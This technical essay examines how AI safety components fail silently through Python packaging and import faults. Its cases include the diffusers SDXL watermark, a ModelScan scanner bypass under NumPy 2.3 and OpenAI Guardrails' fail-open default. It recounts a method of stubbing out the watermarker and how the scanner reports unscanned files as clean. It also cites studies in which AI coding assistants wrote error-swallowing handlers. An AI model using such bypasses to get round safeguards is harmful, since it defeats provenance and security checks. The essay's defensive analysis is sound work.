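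They found that 129,840 releases (3.07%), from 11,666 projects, had module conflicts among their own dependencies. Anyone who installs such a release gets the overwritten files without having chosen two clashing packages. Often the files are identical, so it doesn't matter which copy survives. Files under the same path had different contents in 38,371 releases (0.9% of the total), which is the better estimate of how many could malfunction. Even some of these conflicts are harmless, because the program may never load the affected file.

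The study also found that 21% of packages share a file path with some other package, but this much larger figure is a poor measure of practical risk. The most common shared path is `src/__init__.py`, which is usually a packaging mistake and has no function. Zhu and colleagues also argue that people are more likely to install clashing packages together because these tend to have similar names and purposes. Their main example is a group of about 400 packages with files such as `Gaussiandistribution.py`, but these look like copies of a programming-course exercise, and hardly anyone would install two of them. The argument is more convincing for the `guardrails` packages, which a team might well compare.

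The study did not analyze safety libraries separately, so their rate could be higher or lower than 0.9%. An image filter could conflict with vLLM 0.21.0, which requires `opencv-python-headless`, a version of the image-processing library OpenCV for servers. The filter might require the ordinary `opencv-python` instead, and both packages install a module called `cv2`. OpenCV's documentation warns against installing the two together, but Zhu and colleagues describe a project that did so because one was a transitive dependency.

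These conflicts can last a long time. Of the 4,516 projects whose dependencies had different files under the same path, 1,819 had the problem in every release. Maintainers are often reluctant to rename a module, since that would break their users' code.

A team can test for a particular conflict when it builds the image. Python's standard library can list which installed packages provide a given import name:

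```python
from importlib.metadata import packages_distributions

owners = set(packages_distributions()["guardrails"])
if owners != {"guardrails-ai"}:
    raise SystemExit(f"unexpected owners of guardrails: {owners}")
```

The build stops if `openai-guardrails` is also present or if neither package is installed. Testing only the names of the safety components is better than testing every name in the environment, because some packages deliberately share a top-level name, as many of Google's do with `google`.

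## What a study of 1,429 import bugs shows about silence

When a missing package or a module conflict breaks a safety component, the first sign is usually a failed import. ImportMine, Chen and Li's study of import bugs in Python projects, gives some idea of how often such failures stop a program and how developers respond.

### From 1.6 million commits to 1,429 bugs

The researchers traced the 878,162 project names on PyPI to their public code repositories and kept the 113,622 that had changed in the previous six months. They were able to read the history of 110,165 of these. They then searched three years of commits (recorded changes to the code) for import-related terms and narrowed the results in steps.

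| Step | Left after it |
|---|---|
| Search for import-related terms | 1,611,273 commits |
| Merge duplicates and related commits | 1,577,832 groups |
| Filter on broad signs of an import problem | 33,437 |
| Filter on the changed code | 16,673 |
| Manual review | 1,429 bugs in 1,302 repositories |

The filter on changed code kept a commit only if it involved an import, showed a problem that resulted from it, and contained a fix that connected the two.

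Chen and Li also checked random samples of the groups that the filters had rejected. Two of the 1,155 sampled from the first filter were real import bugs, and an equal sample from the second filter contained none. The first filter rejected about 1.54 million groups, so the same rate would mean roughly 2,700 missed bugs, nearly twice as many as the study confirmed. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two bugs, and the study's 95% confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 700 to 9,700.

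The labels seem reliable. Three reviewers independently classified 385 of the confirmed bugs, and all three agreed on the bug type in 93.8% of cases and on the broad kind of repair in 94.3%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915 for bug type and 0.861 for repair. One reviewer usually decided alone whether a candidate was a bug at all, so that decision has less support.

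Circular imports made up 945 of the bugs (66.1%). In a circular import, module A imports module B, which imports from A before A has finished loading. If B tries to import a function that A has not yet defined, Python raises an `ImportError`. Code that treats a safety library as optional could therefore handle this bug as if the library were not installed.

In another 177 bugs (12.4%), the import pointed to the wrong module or name, or Python found the wrong one. Mishandled optional dependencies accounted for 114 (8.0%), and other failures during import for 99 (6.9%). The remaining 94 included faults in plug-ins, compiled extensions and data files.

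### What the 97.6% figure measures

Of the 1,429 bugs, 1,347 took effect while Python was initialising a module or package, and 1,314 of these (97.6%) stopped or disrupted execution, as expected from Python's default behaviour.

However, the study sorts effects into only two classes. "Availability" effects prevent normal initialisation or execution, while "authority" effects use or change the powers of the running process, for example by opening a network connection or turning off certificate checks. It has no class for a program that catches the error and carries on without a feature, so 97.6% is not the share of import bugs that somebody would notice.

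In one bug in the availability class, the import succeeded. The package `scitex-genai` read an API key from the environment in the default value of a function argument. Python evaluates such defaults once, when it defines the function, so the program ignored any key the user set later. A filter that read the location of its blocklist this way could keep using an old list without raising an error.

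A failed import normally stops execution. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when a safety component silently disappears because its import failed, somebody probably wrote code to handle the failure.

### Repairs that suit a plotting feature

The 114 optional-dependency bugs show how developers come to write that code. In each, a package imported an optional dependency without allowing for its absence, so the program crashed for users who had not installed it. Developers fixed 53 by deferring the import until the program needed it, 47 by adding a guard that handles the missing package, and five by changing what the code imported.

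Suppose a plotting library uses an invented package, `svgkit`, to export charts as SVG files. The same guard can protect this export feature and the chat service's filter:

```python
try:
    import svgkit
except ImportError:
    svgkit = None
formats = ["png", "svg"] if svgkit else ["png"]

# calmfilter is imported with the same guard
checks = [too_long, calmfilter.is_harmful] if calmfilter else [too_long]
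```

If `svgkit` is missing, the user sees a menu without SVG and can install the package, but no user sees that the service runs fewer checks when `calmfilter` is missing. The image-generation library diffusers guards the import of its watermarking package in a similar way.

Deferring the import has a different effect:

```python
def export_svg(chart):
    import svgkit
    return svgkit.render(chart)

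def is_harmful(answer):
    try:
        import calmfilter
        return calmfilter.is_harmful(answer)
    except Exception:   # meant for time-outs
        return False
```

Here `export_svg` raises an error when someone requests an SVG, which is a reasonable time to report a missing package. A deferred filter import would also raise its error at first use, but request-handling code often catches exceptions so that one bad request won't bring down the service. In `is_harmful`, a handler written for time-outs also catches the missing-package error and labels every answer harmless.

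The `lazy` keyword, supported since Python 3.15 (released on 9 October 2026), carries the same risk. Python bans `lazy` inside `try` blocks, but a developer can still import the filter lazily at the top of the file and first use it inside a `try` block, where the handler catches the failed import. According to Galindo Salgado and colleagues, Python retries the import at each later use, so a handler that logged the exception would at least leave a message for every request.

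The developers of `xonsh`, a command shell, made a similar repair. When the shell loads, it searches for plug-ins for Pygments, a syntax-highlighting library, and one broken plug-in could stop the whole search. The developers changed the code to catch the exception and continue. That is clearly right for syntax highlighting, but a service that found its content filters this way would skip a broken filter and start with the rest.

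Chen and Li attribute another 68 bugs to import-time code that relied on a package, setting or other condition without checking that it was present. The most common repair, used in about a third of these, was to declare the missing package as a dependency so that pip installs it. This suits a filter much better, because pip then either installs the package or reports an error. If the package has to stay optional, the library can use a helper that raises an error when the package is missing.

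### Warnings that outlast the repair

Chen and Li tested whether static checkers, which examine code without running it, can find these problems. They built ImportVulBench, a set of 228 pairs of small programs. Each pair reproduces a real bug and its repair, with unrelated code removed. They ran Pylint on the pairs with circular imports and Pyright on those with missing imports, then repeated the test on the original packages.

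| | Warned before the repair | Warning gone after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint, small programs | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Pyright, small programs | 48 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Pylint, original packages | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Pyright, original packages | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Both checkers found every problem in the small programs, but most warnings remained after the repair because a deferred import can still be part of a cycle and a guarded package can still be missing. For most projects such warnings are noise, and a team may well turn them off.

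The persistent warning could be useful for a safety component. If a team runs Pyright in the finished image, Pyright may report that `calmfilter` is missing even though a guard lets the service start. Chen and Li did not test this use, and Pyright missed nine of the 21 missing imports in the original packages, so a team would have to try it on its own code first. A clean result would show only that Pyright could find the package, and the filter could still fail.

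### Bugs that nobody fixed

A bug could enter ImportMine only if a developer noticed and fixed it, and in most cases the changed code also had to show an effect. An import failure that a guard hides is less likely to meet these conditions. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the similar point that bugs in deep-learning libraries are more likely to go unnoticed and persist when they give no clear failure signal.

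ImportMine's second data source gives this inference some support. Chen and Li also searched public security advisories and found 31 import-related vulnerabilities. In four of them, the import set up security-sensitive state, such as authentication or signing settings, incorrectly. Several advisories, for example, involved a default signing secret that was public. A program with that fault runs normally for its users. None of the 1,429 bugs from project histories was of this type. The numbers are small, and advisories are skewed towards security problems, but the comparison suggests that ordinary bug fixes are a poor place to look for quiet failures.

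*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a more direct example. It describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, an automated tool edited eight scripts to read a setting but left out the import the new code needed. Each script raised a `NameError`, which a fail-open handler caught, so all eight skipped their new validation step while every test passed. Wu had fixed the same omission in a single script two days earlier.

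The 22 failures went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days, and people found about 70% of them by reading what the system sent to its user. Reading the output would rarely expose a missing content filter. Wu's figures come from one system and include only failures that were eventually discovered, so they are weak evidence of how long other failures last.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a missing filter either. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) examined the test suites of 25 Python systems. Among methods that raised an exception at least once during testing, the median method did so in one in ten calls. Even a thorough test suite normally runs with the filter installed, so the import succeeds and the `except` branch never runs. To test that branch, a developer has to remove the package or simulate its absence.

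### Swallowed exceptions in AI-written code

Code "swallows" an exception when it catches it and carries on as if nothing had happened. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) lists incorrect exception handling among 14 root causes of bugs in LLM libraries. Two studies from 2026 suggest that AI coding assistants produce a lot of code that could hide errors.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, analysed 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants. They ran static checkers on the code before and after each commit to identify the problems it introduced. The most common problem in Python was broad exception handling, which catches nearly every kind of error, with 41,374 instances (14.9% of the Python total). In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a data file in `except: pass`, which discards any error without a message,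 and developers fixed it within hours.

The count overstates the number of swallowed exceptions, because a broad handler can still log the error or refuse the request. The study had no human comparison group, so the count is not evidence that AI assistants write worse handlers than people do. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells (signs of poor maintainability, including broad handlers) than they introduced.

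Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. A rule-based scanner found 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. In Python, the AI files had 2.27 times as many high-severity findings of all kinds. An earlier pilot with 100 Python files in each group found almost no difference, so the Python result needs replication. The scanner assigns severity by rules of thumb. Parris also did not match the files by purpose, and a web service and a research script may reasonably handle errors differently.

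Parris suggests that training on human feedback teaches models to avoid visible crashes, because people rate a crashing program lower than one that returns a poor result. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Testing it would require comparing code from the same model before and after such training.

AI review may not catch the problem either. Parris gave a language model three individual files to audit. On two of them, including `startup.py`, the model passed every check that the scanner had failed. The scanner can raise false alarms, which may explain some of the disagreement, and Parris compared only one model with it.

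Tests of AI-written code have a similar gap. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked at 4,882 code contributions from five AI agents and found that test coverage was weak for error-handling code in both Java and Python. A coding agent asked to fix a crash caused by a missing `calmfilter` could therefore add a guard that no test exercises. None of these studies looked at safety components in particular, so it is unknown how often this happens to a filter.

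## An image watermark that depends on one optional package

Many developers run Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stability AI's image generator, through diffusers, Hugging Face's Python library for image models. The library can add a watermark to each picture, a faint pattern that most viewers won't notice but that software can detect. It creates the pattern with a separate package, `invisible-watermark`, which is an optional dependency.

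The `add_watermarker` setting controls the watermark. According to *Stable Diffusion XL*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for the library, an operator who leaves it unset gets a watermark only if the package is installed.

### Six cases and one error message

In simplified form, diffusers makes the decision like this when a service loads SDXL:

```python
if add_watermarker is None:          # the operator has not set it
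    add_watermarker = is_invisible_watermark_available()
self.watermark = StableDiffusionXLWatermarker() if add_watermarker else None
```

A 2024 copy of the source code on Hugging Face imports the `StableDiffusionXLWatermarker` class only if the package is installed. Requesting a watermark without the package should therefore raise a `NameError`, because the class would be undefined.

| `add_watermarker` | Package installed | Package missing |
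|---|---|---|
| `True` | Watermark, no message | `NameError`, and the pipeline does not load |
| `False` | No watermark, no message | No watermark, no message |
| Not set | Watermark, no message | No watermark, no message |

In five of the six cases, the operator sees a working image generator and no message about the watermark. Most of the trouble will probably come from the case in the bottom right-hand cell, where the images have no watermark even though nobody decided to leave it out.

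The one error could also be clearer, since it mentions an undefined class but not the package to install. A developer who doesn't recognise the class might delete `add_watermarker=True` to get the service running, and the service would then omit the watermark without raising an error.

If the availability test only checks whether the package is installed, a broken copy should stop the pipeline from loading, because the import has no `try` block around it. This is safer than the `calmfilter` pattern, which treats a broken filter as a missing one.

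The diffusers developers have relaxed this behaviour for another optional package, TorchAO, which shrinks models to save memory. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that, from version 0.42.0, an outdated copy of TorchAO no longer breaks model imports. This change makes sense for a package that saves memory, but the same change to the watermarker could result in unmarked pictures.

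Even when the watermarker is on, it returns images less than 256 pixels wide unmarked and without a message, according to a copy of its code on Hugging Face. This should rarely matter, since SDXL's default width is 1,024 pixels.

The pipeline also skips the watermark if the caller asks for "latents", the compressed form in which the model builds a picture. This is reasonable when a second model will finish the picture, but a service that decodes the latents with its own code gets an unmarked image.

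One demo on Hugging Face contains a modified copy of the pipeline that is still described as adding a watermark if the package is installed. However, the code always sets the watermarker to `None`, even if the operator has asked for a watermark.

### How the error became optional

The missing package used to be harder to overlook. In 2023, a user of diffusers 0.18.1 started a discussion titled *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*. They had generated a picture of a burger and fries twice from the same random seed, with and without the watermark, and found stray pixels in the watermarked copy. Another participant had noticed red dots.

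A third participant was generating training images for a master's thesis. Their script stopped with an error because `invisible-watermark` was missing, so they installed it. They then worried that the hidden watermark would affect the data.

Version 0.19.2 made the watermarker optional "under certain circumstances", which the release notes presented as a usability improvement. The change helped people like the student, who needed pictures but didn't need to record where they came from. But it also let a company put SDXL online without the package and get no error.

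The first participant had made the unmarked burger with a cruder method, replacing the watermarker with an object that returns every picture unchanged. The method spread from this discussion to a later thread, *pink or green/orange dots in generated images*, about a faster version of SDXL called SDXL-Lightning. A user there pasted in the same lines of code to get rid of coloured dots and suggested adding them to the model's example code. The user was running the old version 0.21.1, and another participant saw no dots with 0.26.3.

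A service that still contains those lines has the package installed and a watermarker that isn't `None`, so a check for either would pass.

Whether a new service has the package depends largely on which installation instructions its developer followed. The SDXL base model's card on Hugging Face lists it among several packages to install by hand. Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-refiner Model Card*, for the model that adds fine detail, includes the package in its text but omits it from the "How to use" snippet. A developer who copies that snippet gets a working pipeline without a watermark.

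Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* recommends the package to help people identify generated images. The Korean edition of the Hugging Face guide gives this command:

```
pip install invisible-watermark>=0.2.0
```

Most command shells interpret an unquoted `>` as an instruction to write output to a file. pip therefore never receives the minimum version, and its ordinary messages go into a file called `=0.2.0`. pip still installs the package if it is missing, but leaves an older copy in place.

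### What a survey of 50 image generators could detect

Outside researchers have measured how many image generators mark their pictures, but not how many have lost a watermark by accident. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used systems, including websites, phone apps, and models people can try on Hugging Face. They generated at least two pictures with each system's standard settings, using the prompt "A PhD student" and a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

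The researchers then examined each picture's metadata, looked for signed records of its origin, and ran two watermark detectors, one from Google and one from the open-source library that Stability AI uses. They also read the systems' documentation and any public code.

The paper reports machine-readable marking in 19 of 50 systems (38%). Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. The abstract calls the practices of these 19 "adequate", which seems generous because five of them marked only some of their pictures. The most common method, used by 12, was a metadata entry that anyone can easily remove, and only eight had an invisible watermark.

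In six of those eight, the provider had not disclosed the watermark, and the researchers found it with the open-source detector. Some of these providers may not have known it was there. A default that depends on an installed package can add a watermark by accident as well as leave one out. Some of the marks, though, could have come from a model supplier instead.

The researchers did not have access to the packages on each server, so they could not determine how many of the 31 unmarked systems lacked a watermark because of a missing package. An operator could also have turned the watermark off or used the stand-in. Only three of the 31 systems named SDXL or a model derived from it, although others named no model or offered many to choose from.

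One of those three was the SDXL demo on Hugging Face's own model page. A participant in the 2023 discussion had already tested Hugging Face's hosted version of the model. The watermark is a fixed message of 48 bits (ones and zeros). Almost all the pictures the participant generated with diffusers on their own machine matched all 48 bits, but pictures from the hosted service typically matched only 21. The message contains 21 zeros, so a detector that read every bit as zero would get the same score.

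This result suggests that the pipeline never added a watermark, but JPEG compression could also have erased one. The same participant found that compression could reduce the match from 85% to 56%, not much better than guessing. They did not say whether the hosted service returned JPEG files.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output from August 2026 in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues interpret this duty as falling on whoever provides the app or website, not on the developer of the underlying model. Providers can use methods other than watermarks, so a missing package does not necessarily break the law. But a provider that relies on this watermark alone could fail to comply because its installation command left out the package.

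### A missing safety checker leaves more evidence

diffusers has another safety component for older versions of Stable Diffusion, a classifier that replaces pictures it considers sexually explicit with black ones. This safety checker can also go missing without anyone choosing to remove it, typically because of the format in which somebody has shared a model. (The SDXL pipeline has no setting for a safety checker, so it does not arise there.)

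diffusers normally stores a model as several folders, one for each component. Some popular web interfaces instead use a single checkpoint file, and Hugging Face's *Loading Pipelines and Models via from_single_file* explains how to load one. These files generally contain the image model but not the checker. Older versions of diffusers fetched the checker separately. In newer source code on Hugging Face, the function that does this is called `_legacy_load_safety_checker`, and a pipeline loaded from a single file generally has no checker unless the operator supplies one.

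When diffusers builds one of these pipelines without a checker, it logs a warning that the checker is disabled and that operators should not expose unfiltered results to the public. The warning can be confusing because it attributes the missing checker to a setting the operator may never have touched.

The configuration of a model converted from a single file into the folder format can list no checker and also set `requires_safety_checker` to false, which suppresses the warning. The person who converted the model may have had good reasons for this, but the next operator inherits the settings without being alerted to them.

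The output also shows whether the safety checker ran. Each result has a field called `nsfw_content_detected`, which is false for a picture that passed the check. In *Lesson 10 official topic*, a forum thread for an online deep-learning course, a participant switched off the checker and the field changed to `None`. A developer who looks at the field can therefore tell an unchecked picture from one that passed. The SDXL output has no equivalent field for the watermark.

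An occasional black picture is less reliable evidence that the checker is running. The same participant kept getting one after switching off the checker, so that picture must have had another cause.

### Keeping the watermark optional but not silent

There are good reasons to keep the watermark optional. A researcher who generates pictures for a private experiment gains little from it, and may not want an extra package or a hidden pattern in the data. Hugging Face's guide also allows for operators who have other ways of distributing images safely. Compression can erase this watermark, so losing it matters less than losing a robust one would.

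These arguments justify an off switch, but they don't require the pipeline to stay silent when nobody has used it. The smallest useful change to diffusers would be a warning in the one ambiguous case:

```python
if add_watermarker is None:
    add_watermarker = is_invisible_watermark_available()
    if not add_watermarker:
        logger.warning("invisible-watermark is not installed; "
                       "images will not carry a watermark")
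```

This would fit easily into the existing code. The pipeline already uses the same logger to warn people when it cuts words from a prompt that is too long. Hobbyists who found the new message annoying could set `add_watermarker=False`, which would also show anyone reading the code that the watermark was left out on purpose.

An operator who needs the watermark can set `add_watermarker=True` without waiting for that change. The pipeline will then fail to load if the package is missing, though with an obscure `NameError`. This setting won't catch the stand-in object or a service that decodes its own latents. To catch those, the operator can run the detector on finished pictures, after any compression, and look for a match close to 48 bits. Several pictures are worth testing, because the participant who compared the hosted and local versions sometimes got only 27 matching bits from an uncompressed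 picture that should have had the watermark.

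## A model-file scanner broken by a NumPy upgrade

A safety component can also fail when every package it needs is installed, because one of those packages has changed. ModelScan is a model-file scanner made by Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard. Version 0.8.8 cannot check one type of file when NumPy 2.3 or later is installed, but its summary still reads "No issues found!"

### Why model files need scanning

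Many Python libraries save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include function calls, so loading a stranger's file can run their code. PyTorch has restricted this by default since version 2.6, but other programs still load pickle files without restrictions. The PyPI page for Protect AI's ModelScan tool lists theft of cloud credentials and altered model results among the possible consequences.

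ModelScan reads a model file without loading it, looks for unsafe operations, and ranks what it finds by severity, from low to critical. Teams can run it by hand on a downloaded model or build it into their deployment pipeline.

The failure affects files in NumPy's formats. NumPy is the package that most Python machine-learning software uses for arrays of numbers. A `.npy` file stores one array, and a `.npz` file is a zip archive of several. Each array starts with a header that gives the format version and the type of data. According to NumPy's documentation, the data after the header is raw bytes for ordinary numbers, but a pickle for an array of Python objects. ModelScan therefore has to read the header to check whether there is a pickle to inspect.

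NumPy loads a pickled array only if the program sets `allow_pickle=True`, so a file that the scanner misses mainly endangers programs that use this setting.

### The function that moved

While reading the header, ModelScan calls `numpy.lib.format._check_version`, a three-line function that rejects unknown format versions. The leading underscore marks the function as private, which by convention means that NumPy's developers can change or remove it without warning and other packages shouldn't rely on it.

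Two reports differ on when the call stopped working. *ModelScan NumPy 2 NPY scanner bypass validation artifact* attributes the failure to "NumPy 2.x" in general. *PoC for Huntr Report*, written for a programme that pays people to find flaws in AI software, describes tests of a series of releases, in which the function was available up to NumPy 2.2.0 and missing from 2.3.0 onwards.

NumPy's source code supports the later date. *Coverage for … numpy/lib/format.py* (2024), a test-coverage report from April 2024, shows the file with NumPy 2.0's module layout and `_check_version` still in it. The confusion is understandable because NumPy 2.0 separated public functions from private ones and removed about 80% of the objects in `numpy.lib`.

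NumPy's developers didn't delete the function in 2.3 either. A later copy of the source, NumPy's *NPY format*, contains the same lines in a file that exposes only its public functions as `numpy.lib.format`. A ModelScan developer would not have learned of the problem from the NumPy 2.3.0 release notes, which warn of an unusual number of code clean-ups that users may not see but do not mention the move.

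ModelScan's developers may have used private functions because NumPy's public functions for reading headers cover only format versions 1.0 and 2.0, not 3.0, which allows Unicode field names. The private function `_read_array_header` handles all three. According to the *validation artifact* report, ModelScan calls that function too, and it is also no longer available under its old name. Restoring `_check_version` alone would therefore only move the error to the next call.

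### Who gets the broken combination

ModelScan requires NumPy 1.24.3 or later, with no upper limit, so pip normally installs the newest NumPy that supports the user's version of Python. ModelScan supports Python 3.9 to 3.12, while NumPy 2.3 supports only 3.11 and later. A fresh install on Python 3.10 therefore gets an older NumPy and should scan `.npy` files properly, but one on Python 3.11 or 3.12 gets a version that breaks the scanner. A team could lose this check just by moving its build image to a newer Python.

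The incompatibility already existed when Protect AI published 0.8.8. PyPI's upload record lists Python 3.12.12, which came out in October 2025, four months after NumPy 2.3.0. Perhaps the developers tested with an older NumPy recorded in a lockfile, while users installed a newer one.

Nothing looks wrong in the installed environment. `pip check` passes because NumPy 2.4 satisfies the declared range. `import modelscan` should also succeed, because Python looks up the missing function only when ModelScan scans a NumPy file. Other formats have their own scanners, so a team that mostly downloads pickled PyTorch models would probably keep getting correct results.

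No repaired release appears to be available, as PyPI's page shows 0.8.8 as the newest version.

### A clean summary for an unscanned file

The Huntr report includes a direct comparison. Its author scanned the same harmless test file, which ModelScan ought to flag, with two versions of NumPy:

| | NumPy 2.2.0 | NumPy 2.4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 issue, rated critical | "No issues found!" |
| Error message | None | `numpy.lib.format` has no attribute `_check_version` |
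| Exit code | 1 | 3 |

ModelScan prints the error before the summary and again below it, but a person who reads only the summary will think the file passed. The JSON output has the same problem. It gives `total_issues` as 0 and lists the error separately, though it also gives a scanned-file count of 0.

When the author scanned a folder containing one clean file and one that the scanner should have flagged, both files produced the same error. The summary again reported no issues.

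The exit code, the number a command returns to the script that ran it, is more useful. ModelScan returned a non-zero code in every test, so a pipeline that accepts only 0 would have stopped.

However, the specific exit code is misleading. Protect AI documents 2 as an error during scanning and 3 as "No supported files were passed to the tool". The failed scan in the table returned 3, probably because ModelScan had not finished scanning any files. A company that runs ModelScan on every code repository, including many without models, could sensibly allow code 3, and would then let the unscanned file through.

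The Huntr report does not claim that any real pipeline makes this mistake or checks only the number of issues. The nearest evidence is Protect AI's example of calling ModelScan from Python, which checks `scanner.issues.all_issues` but not the list of errors. The example then prints a report, so a person could still see the message, but an automated service built on the same check would treat the file as clean.

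A pipeline that reads the JSON report can protect itself with a few lines:

```python
import json

with open("scan.json") as f:
    report = json.load(f)

summary = report["summary"]
if (report["errors"] or summary["total_issues"]
        or summary["scanned"]["total_scanned"] == 0):
    raise SystemExit("model files not cleared for loading")
```

This stops the pipeline if ModelScan finds an issue, reports an error or scans nothing. It does not catch a file that ModelScan skips while scanning others successfully, so the list of skipped files is still worth comparing with what the team expected.

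### Three causes, and the one that made the failure quiet

The failure needed a private function, an open-ended version range, and a summary that ignores errors. Changing any one of these would have helped, but in different ways:

| Single change to ModelScan | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Use public NumPy functions or its own header reader | The scan works with NumPy 2.3 and later |
| Require NumPy below 2.3 | pip installs an older NumPy, or reports a conflict if another package needs a newer one |
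| Report an unscanned file as a failure in the summary | The scan still fails, but the user is told |

Only the change to the summary would have made this failure visible. It would also reveal errors unrelated to NumPy, such as a damaged file or a shortage of memory. Replacing the private functions fixes only a known fault, but it is still necessary because the scanner would otherwise always report failure.

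The Huntr report recommends all three changes and a known-positive test that ModelScan's developers would run against every NumPy version they claim to support.

ModelAudit, a scanner published by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, shows how simple the change to the summary could be. In Promptfoo's template for custom scanners, the code that catches an exception adds an issue with the severity "ERROR" to the results, so anyone who counts issues will see that something went wrong. However, the template then marks the scan as successful, which could mislead a program that reads only that flag.

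NumPy's developers handled an earlier incompatibility more carefully. Packages compiled for NumPy 1 can fail under NumPy 2. A copy of the NumPy source shows that, in one such case, it raises an `ImportError` advising the user to install `numpy<2` or upgrade the affected package. It also writes the message directly to the error stream, so the user can see it even if the calling program discards the exception. A comment in the code explains that older NumPy versions hide the exception and some test plug-ins seem to suppress it.

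### Scanners that need an extra

ModelScan can also miss files if its installation is incomplete. Its TensorFlow scanner needs the `tensorflow` extra, and its scanner for HDF5, a format Keras has used to save neural networks, needs the `h5py` extra. Near the top of its page, Protect AI says that ModelScan protects users of TensorFlow and Keras, then gives `pip install modelscan` as the quick way to start. It mentions the extras only further down, under "Installation".

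The page does not explain what a plain installation reports for an HDF5 file. If ModelScan records an error, the user might see the same reassuring summary as in the NumPy case. If it skips the file, the documentation suggests that the user has to add `--show-skipped` to see its name. In a folder that also contains a clean pickle file, a skipped HDF5 file might not affect the exit code. A team can check its own installation by scanning a harmless HDF5 file and confirming that ModelScan counts it as scanned.

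ModelAudit also has extras for particular formats, but its documentation at least shows the message for a missing package, "h5py not installed, cannot scan Keras H5 files". Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists another extra, `numpy1`, for people who still use NumPy 1.x. Putting the major version in the extra's name makes the dependency on NumPy 1.x easier to see.

### Upgrades that change results without an error

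ModelScan's failure began with an exception, but an upgrade can also change a result while the code runs normally, as when scikit-learn changed the `gamma` default from `'auto'` to `'scale'`. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* credits this example to Montandon and colleagues, who studied changed default arguments in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas.

The setting matters for a support vector machine, a classifier that relies on the similarity between examples. With its usual similarity measure, two examples at distance *d* have a similarity of exp(−gamma × *d*²). The old default set gamma to 1 divided by the number of features, and the new default also divides by the variance of the data.

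Suppose a team trains a toxicity classifier on texts, each represented by a vector of 1,000 word weights scaled to length 1. The old default gives a gamma of 0.001. The variance of such data is about 0.001, so the new default gives a gamma of about 1. Two texts with no words in common have a squared distance of 2. The old default gives them a similarity of 0.998, nearly the same as for identical texts, while the new one gives them 0.135.

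The new default is probably better for this data. But if the team chose a cut-off score for the old classifier, that cut-off may now block too much or too little. The effect appears only when somebody retrains the classifier, which could be months after the upgrade, because a saved classifier keeps its old gamma.

The change was not entirely silent, since scikit-learn 0.20 and 0.21 warned when code relied on the old default. A team that upgraded straight from 0.19 to 0.22, or that suppressed warnings in its training script, would have missed the warning. Setting `gamma` explicitly avoids the problem, as does explicitly setting any other parameter whose default affects what a filter blocks.

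NumPy 2.3 contains changes of this kind too. Its `unique_values` function used to return sorted results, though this was never guaranteed, and now may return them unsorted. A filter that relied on the order to match scores with category codes could assign a score to the wrong category. According to the release notes, sums may also differ slightly and `histogram` may choose different bins. The small differences in sums should rarely affect a filter unless a score is very close to the cut-off.

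Tests that check results can catch such changes. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites work by Jayasuriya and colleagues on changes in behaviour that broke the tests of dependent projects. The tests failed through exceptions about as often as through failed comparisons. Changes that caused only a failed comparison might have gone unnoticed in a running service, where no test checks the result.

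### What an upper limit costs

An upper limit on the NumPy version would have kept this combination out of most new installations. Protect AI could have set one without guessing about future releases, because NumPy 2.3 was already available when it published version 0.8.8.

Adding the limit now may not help, because pip can still choose the old release. If Protect AI published a version 0.8.9 that required NumPy below 2.3, and another package in the same environment needed NumPy 2.4, pip could backtrack to 0.8.8, which has no limit, just as it backtracked with JupyterHub. The requirement that Protect AI suggests for users' projects, `modelscan >= 0.1.1`, allows this. A team can prevent it by requiring at least 0.8.9. Protect AI could also "yank" 0.8.8 on PyPI, which makes pip ignore that release unless somebody asks for exactly that version.

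Limits also need maintenance. Teckids' *Update dependency numpy to &lt;2.5.2* proposes raising one project's limit on NumPy. NumPy has since reached 2.5.3, so even the raised limit is out of date. A limit at the next minor version, such as 2.6, would need fewer changes but would let in every patch release before it. A limit of this kind would still have blocked the move from 2.2 to 2.3 that broke ModelScan.

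If the maintainers stop work, an old version limit can block NumPy security fixes and cause conflicts like the one between LLM Guard and vLLM. Without a limit, an abandoned scanner will keep installing with newer NumPy versions that nobody has tested it with, which seems worse for a safety component than a visible conflict.

For ModelScan a limit costs little, because the scanner only needs to read files and can easily have its own virtual environment. Until Protect AI releases a repair, a team can install it there with its own limit:

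```
pip install "modelscan==0.8.8" "numpy<2.3"
```

The quotation marks keep the shell from misreading the `<`. When a fixed version is released, the team should remove both restrictions and scan a test file again before relying on the result.

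## A guardrail library that reports an error as no violation

When a check crashes in OpenAI Guardrails (the `openai-guardrails` package, which shares an import name with `guardrails-ai`), the library by default reports that the check found no violation, and the request goes ahead. This behavior is by design, whereas ModelScan's clean summary for an unscanned file was a bug. The library records the crash, but an application has to look for that record.

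### How the checks run

A developer replaces the ordinary OpenAI client, which a program uses to send requests to a model, with `GuardrailsOpenAI` or its asynchronous version. A configuration file lists the checks. The built-in ones include checks that look for personal data, jailbreak attempts and links to blocked sites.

OpenAI divides the checks into three stages. Preflight checks run before the request goes to the model, input checks run while the model is working, and output checks run on its answer.

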